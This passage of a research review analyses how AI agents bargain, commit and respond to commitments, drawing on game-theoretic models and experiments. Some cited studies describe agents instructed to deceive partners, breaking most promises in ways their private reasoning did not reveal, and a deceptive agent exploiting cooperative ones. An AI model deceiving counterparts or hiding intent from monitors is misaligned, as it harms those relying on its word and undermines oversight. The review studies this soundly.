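The remaining possible source of selection is users switching agents. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats the choice among 13 language models as a game in its own right, with payoffs from simulated markets. It uses simulations partly because records of real transactions are not publicly available at scale. Users may well be abandoning agents that bargain badly, but outsiders can't check this without such records.

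### Can agents recognise commitment and respond to it?

An adaptive player needs to recognise its opponent's commitment and then make the best reply. Language models seem better at recognising than at replying. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiating agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents used it to model those preferences accurately early on, but did not reliably get better deals. The final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers, so an extreme opening offer may work much like a commitment, even though it is not binding.

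In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI models choose the best reply to their partners' play. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute some of them to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of a 120-unit target, all of them risked losing what they had kept. In each of 1,000 games, one of five commercial models played with five scripted partners. The model made the best choices in only 186 games, and in all of these the best choice was the equal share that most of the models contributed anyway. When the partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and the best reply was to contribute nothing, but no model consistently did so.

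These agents resemble obstinate players with a habit more than adaptive ones, although most paid less when their partners were generous. They weren't playing a bargaining game, however, and more capable models may choose better replies.

Recognition is easier when agents act through programs that others can read. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

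Most AI agents are not short programs, though, and what they say about themselves may be worthless as evidence. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) told some agents to deceive their partners, and these agents broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate. A classifier using the agents' private reasoning could not tell sincere promises from false ones. A classifier using the activity inside the network separated them perfectly, although the agent had meant to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 cases. An opponent without access to that activity would have had little evidence of whether a promise was sincere.

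*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems could even be worse than humans at making credible commitments, because humans share an evolutionary history, while separately trained systems may have little in common. It considers having a much more capable system check the agents' intentions, having agents vouch for others they understand well, or having an agent hand its commitment to a simple automatic device that anyone can inspect. The first remedy might take more resources than the resulting deals are worth.

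### What bargaining experiments have found

Affonso's games included the Nash demand game. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 per cent of the surplus, and OpenAI's newest models demanded more. When models from different developers met, average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent, whether or not a model was cooperative in other games.

Most of these averages are modest. If an opponent always demands 0.4, a player can get 0.6 by asking for it, but a demand of 0.9 gets nothing. A fixed modest demand therefore limits how much an opponent can profitably demand, whereas an adaptive player concedes to any demand. We can't tell from the averages whether these models held fixed demands or adapted, because the models played several rounds with the full history in view and could have adjusted.

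In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), two players simultaneously assigned disks to themselves or each other, and both lost 20 per cent of a disk's value if their assignments clashed. The open-weight model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a cooperative player when matched with recorded human choices.

Other experiments use reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats actions that have earned it more. This resembles selection, but among one agent's actions rather than among agents. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that such agents divide money more fairly in the ultimatum game than agents who imitate successful neighbours, especially if they give more weight to past experience and future rewards. When *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026) added a reward for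 fairness, strategies that often led to failed divisions disappeared.

Learning can also turn two initially identical agents into something like an obstinate player and an adaptive one. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two agents had to reach their targets without colliding. One learned to go straight and the other to get out of the way, although they could have shared the effort of avoiding each other. However, because there were only two agents, the one that went straight never met another like itself.

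*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested a population of 24 agents that had settled on a name for something, where a few committed agents then insisted on a different name. With two of the language models, the population switched when 20 per cent of agents were committed. With five others, it took 30 per cent or more, and with another two the population never switched. The committed agents gained influence but not a larger payoff, because everyone benefits equally from using the same name.

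Four studies come closest to Ellingsen's approach, since they ask which types of AI agent would spread if higher payoffs meant more copies. One of them, *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), simulated selection in populations of 12 agents with different attitudes. The others did the same kind of calculation with payoffs from games that language models had played:

| Study | Game | Types | What selection favoured |
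|---|---|---|---|
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Repeated prisoner's dilemma between programs | Cooperative, deceptive, payoff-maximising | Cooperative or deceptive agents, depending on the initial mix |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Collecting coins, where taking the other player's coins hurts them | The same | Payoff-maximising agents |
| Tirapongprasert and colleagues | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Neutral, benevolent, deceptive | Usually neutral agents without messages, and benevolent ones with messages |
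| *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* | Repeated social dilemma | Aggressive, cooperative, neutral | Aggressive agents more often when moves could go wrong |
| Huynh and colleagues | Shared pool with a target | Five commercial models | The lowest contributor in a population of 6, but an equal contributor in one of 30 when the risk was moderate or high |

None of these is a bargaining game. Nobody appears to have tested obstinate against adaptive AI agents in a demand game under selection.

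The studies confirm that selection need not make a population better off. In the payoffs that Tirapongprasert and colleagues report, neutral agents earn 2.33 per round with each other. A benevolent newcomer earns 2.34 from them and can therefore spread, but benevolent agents earn only 1.90 with each other. The newcomer's advantage of 0.01 is too small to be certain of. Still, the pattern is the same as when each increase in greed benefits the first players to try it but leaves the population worse off once it spreads.

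### The race to commit first

Future AI agents might be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, for example by rewriting their own code. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about advanced AI, argues that this could end badly:

1. Some agents care only about the consequences of their choices. They give in to a credible commitment once they learn of it, and they make such commitments themselves when they expect others to give in.
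2. Among these agents, whoever commits first gets more. An agent is "first" if the other side learns of its commitment before deciding what to do.
3. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully or learned much about the others.
4. Two agents may commit without knowing of each other's commitment. If the commitments are incompatible, neither agent can back down.

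The first premise combines Ellingsen's adaptive and greedy types in a single agent, which concedes if it is late and demands most of the surplus if it is early.

A small example shows why such agents would race even though it hurts them both. Suppose two agents can each either rush to commit to 0.9 or wait. If only one rushes, it gets 0.9 and the other gets 0.1. If both wait, they split equally. If both rush, their commitments clash with probability $c$, and otherwise each is equally likely to be first, so each expects

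$$0.5\,(1-c).$$

An agent that waits while the other rushes gets only 0.1, so it does better to rush if clashes happen less than 80 per cent of the time. If they happen 30 per cent of the time, both agents rush and expect 0.35 each, although each would get 0.5 if both waited. Agents have less reason to rush when they can commit only to smaller demands. If the most they can commit to is 0.6, waiting secures 0.4, and an agent whose opponent rushes does better to rush only if clashes happen less than 20 per cent of the time.

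Even agents that want to be fair can clash if they define fairness differently. In the essay's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one considers the Nash share the most that anyone may fairly demand, and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky share. In the earlier example with a seller and a buyer, these solutions give the seller 0.667 and 0.618 of the surplus, so the two systems could end up fighting over about 5 per cent of it.

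One objection is that AI systems may not ruin themselves with threats, since people seldom do. The essay argues that AI systems could make irrevocable commitments more easily than people, might be harder to retaliate against and might care less about their reputations. Another objection is that a clever agent would see the danger and choose a better commitment, but the essay argues that the pressure to commit early works against the careful thinking this would take. It holds that the stakes justify working on the problem, but does not claim that disaster is the default.

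The first premise is the easiest to attack. If an agent doesn't give in to commitments, others gain nothing by rushing to make them. Fair players already refuse to give in, but they lose the whole deal whenever they meet a greedy opponent.

### Refusing just often enough

An agent can make greed unprofitable without refusing every greedy demand. Suppose it regards half as fair, and its opponent is committed to 0.6. If the agent gives in five times out of six, the opponent averages 0.5, exactly what a fair demand would have earned. If it gives in slightly less often, the opponent would have done better to ask for half. In general, the agent accepts a demand of $d$ with a probability slightly below

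$$\frac{1}{2d}.$$

This probability is about 83 per cent for a demand of 0.6, 56 per cent for 0.9 and 50 per cent for a demand for everything. Against a player who demands 0.6, the agent averages about 0.33, whereas a fair player would get nothing and an adaptive one would get 0.4.

Suppose everyone in a population follows this rule and splits equally with anyone who doesn't demand more than half. The incumbents earn 0.5, and a greedy newcomer earns slightly less whatever it demands, so selection removes greedy players even if they don't understand the rule. In a single negotiation, however, the rule deters only opponents who expect it. An opponent already committed to 0.6 won't change its demand, and the deal will fail about one time in six.

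The rule is fragile when some of the population is adaptive. Let $e$ be what a greedy player averages against players who follow the rule, and let $a$ be the share of adaptive players. The greedy player earns $ad+(1-a)e$, which is more than 0.5 if

$$a>\frac{0.5-e}{d-e}.$$

| What greed earns from the rule | Adaptive share needed to demand 1 | To demand 0.9 | To demand 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 2% | 2% | 9% |
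| 0.45 | 9% | 11% | 33% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 20% | 50% |
| 0 (always refuse) | 50% | 56% | 83% |

If a demand for everything earns 0.45 from players who follow the rule, it becomes profitable once about 9 per cent of the population is adaptive. Greedy players nearly break even against rule-followers, so they need only a few adaptive opponents to profit. A population of fair players can include far more adaptive players before greed becomes profitable, because a greedy player gets nothing from a fair one.

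Chance can easily raise the adaptive share to 9 per cent. In a population of 100 like Dawid and Dermietzel's, where everyone earns the same, an adaptive type that starts with one agent has an 11 per cent chance of reaching that share before it dies out, and a 2 per cent chance of reaching half. A mixture is safer, because if 20 per cent of the population always refuses greedy demands, the adaptive share can rise to about 25 per cent before demanding everything pays.

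Following the rule is itself a commitment, because once an opponent is stuck at 0.6, accepting 0.4 is always better than refusing, and an agent that reconsiders then will give in every time. Opponents also can't easily distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one that always accepts, since an agent that accepts 83 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance of accepting ten times in a row.

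The rule reduces the damage when two agents disagree about what is fair. Suppose the seller insists on 0.667 and the buyer thinks 0.618 is fair. The buyer can accept with a probability slightly below 0.618/0.667, or about 93 per cent. The seller then gains nothing by asking for more than the buyer thinks fair, and only about 7 per cent of deals fail.

### Programs that read one another

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes a more general way for agents to avoid both giving in and locking in a demand. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them, and a program can base its demand on what it learns about the other program. For example, Alice's program might make a conditional commitment to demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise to accept no less than half and fight if they disagree.

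We can add Alice's program to the demand game as a new type, the conditional player, which takes everything from adaptive players and splits equally with fair players and with copies of itself. In a population that is 60 per cent fair, 30 per cent adaptive and 10 per cent conditional, fair players earn 0.5 on average, adaptive players 0.45 and conditional players 0.65.

An unconditionally greedy player would earn only 0.3 here and needs an adaptive majority to succeed. A conditional player profits whenever there are adaptive players, because it never clashes with fair ones. Its success drives out the adaptive players, who now earn less than everyone else. The remaining fair and conditional players split equally, so bargaining doesn't break down. Adaptive players can't drift back in as long as some conditional players remain, so the equal split is more secure than in Ellingsen's model.

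This good outcome depends on the programs reading one another correctly and having compatible minimums. If Bob's program accepts no less than 0.55, the two will fight over the remaining 0.05.

DiGiovanni's model also covers what happens before the agents settle on programs. At any time, an agent can commit to some limits on its future program, open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. For example, Alice might commit early to never accepting less than half and leave the rest of her program open until she knows more.

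Alice might also choose not to learn what Bob has committed to. Suppose she wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob could exploit the delay by committing to a high demand, but only if he expects her to find out and adjust. If she blocks that information, his commitment is pointless, just as greedy demands win nothing from players who can't recognise them. But Bob may also refuse to learn what Alice has committed to, and both may then commit to demanding too much.

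DiGiovanni's agents choose under uncertainty, may have wrong beliefs about each other, and can change in ability along the way. DiGiovanni does not assume that they will reach a Nash equilibrium. In an evolutionary model, selection over many encounters removes types that make poor choices. Two powerful AI systems that negotiate once over something irreplaceable would not have those encounters to correct them.

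The model makes strong simplifications. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that nobody has private information and that only two agents interact at a time. It also leaves out reputation and developers' choices.

### Learning to make binding agreements

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents that could bind themselves only by mutual consent. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they must carry out their proposals; otherwise each agent chooses its action freely.

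The agents learned by trial and error to increase their own rewards, accounting for how their proposals would affect the others' willingness to commit. In one version, training also discouraged proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it almost every time, and to defect when they had no agreement. They also learned to reject an agreement in which they would cooperate while the other defected. Agents trained without a way to commit ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. In a public goods game with groups of up to ten, the version with the extra training reached agreement more than 99 per cent of the time.

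In one of the games, if the players chose different actions, one got 2 and the other lost 1. If they chose the same action, both got nothing. No agreement about a single round could benefit both players. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

Requiring everyone's consent removes the advantage of committing first, because an agent can't bind itself to a demand of 0.9 and leave the other to take what remains. Commitment then helps the agents reach agreements instead of exploiting each other, but only if they have no other way to bind themselves.

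The agents learned together, so the experiment doesn't show whether those that propose agreements would spread among other types. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) studies this kind of selection in a mathematical model. In the model, two firms do best if they adopt different technologies, but one technology is more profitable than the other. A firm can pay to arrange an agreement, and any firm that breaks it must pay compensation.

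Firms that can commit to an agreement must still bargain over how to share its benefits, and whether the firms that arrange agreements succeed depends strongly on that division. If the better technology earns 5, the other technology earns 1 and arranging the agreement costs 0.2, a firm that arranges it and takes the better technology must pay the other firm 1.9 for both to end up with 2.9.

### Does training agents to accommodate invite greed?

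If developers train agents to be agreeable and to close deals, most agents could end up adaptive, and committing to a greedy demand would then be advantageous. In Ellingsen's model, this requires adaptive players to outnumber fair ones, but fewer adaptive players are needed if the fair players refuse greedy demands only some of the time.

Some experiments suggest that agents can gain by exploiting cooperative ones. In a game with a shared resource, Tirapongprasert and colleagues grouped one deceptive agent with three benevolent ones. When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent earned 7.13 per round and the others 1.38. Without messages, the gap narrowed to 3.76 against 2.14. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that every type of agent they tested generally did best against cooperative agents, although the exploitation was moderate.

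But developers can make an agent accommodating without making it adaptive in Ellingsen's sense, which would mean conceding to every commitment. Training might produce an agent with a fixed modest demand, so that opponents gain only from mild greed, or one that is flexible about delivery dates and payment terms but never accepts less than half of the gains.

Developers also choose policies for many agents at once. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) models a population in which a few language models instruct all the players. A new policy may then reach half the market overnight, rather than starting as a rare newcomer.

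Suppose that two companies each supply half of all agents, and that agents from the same company always split equally. Each company can have its agents either accommodate the other company's agents or demand 0.9 when they meet them. Agents average 0.5 if both companies accommodate and 0.25 if both demand 0.9. If only one demands 0.9, its agents average 0.70 and the other's average 0.30. Each company therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what its rival chooses. Central control prevents clashes among a company's own agents, but the company still has an incentive to exploit the other's. It loses that incentive if its rival's agents insist on half, because demanding 0.9 then earns its agents an average of 0.25 instead of 0.5.

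Reputation gives agents another reason to stand firm. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites a 2000 result that fairness can evolve if proposers know which deals a responder has accepted before. A responder that refuses a demand of 0.9 gives up 0.1 now, but gains 0.4 later if the refusal persuades another opponent to split equally instead of demanding 0.9. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if the chance of this is more than one in four. The incentive may be stronger for AI agents, since thousands of copies of a model could share one reputation.

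Such a reputation may not last, however, because a new version of a model can behave differently under the same name. Affonso points out that a company that replaced GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini, expecting the same cooperative behaviour, would have got a model that mostly defects. After such a change, opponents would have to learn again what the model will accept.

Finally, agents may renegotiate. Two agents that each demand 0.9 would both gain by dropping their demands and splitting equally. One of DiGiovanni's examples is software that keeps an agent's original commitment separate from a rule for renegotiating it. Renegotiation would prevent the worst waste, but it would also make greedy demands less risky, because a greedy agent could then behave like the bluffers described earlier. Unless opponents learn to ignore a greedy agent's first demand, accommodating agents would get less of the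 surplus.
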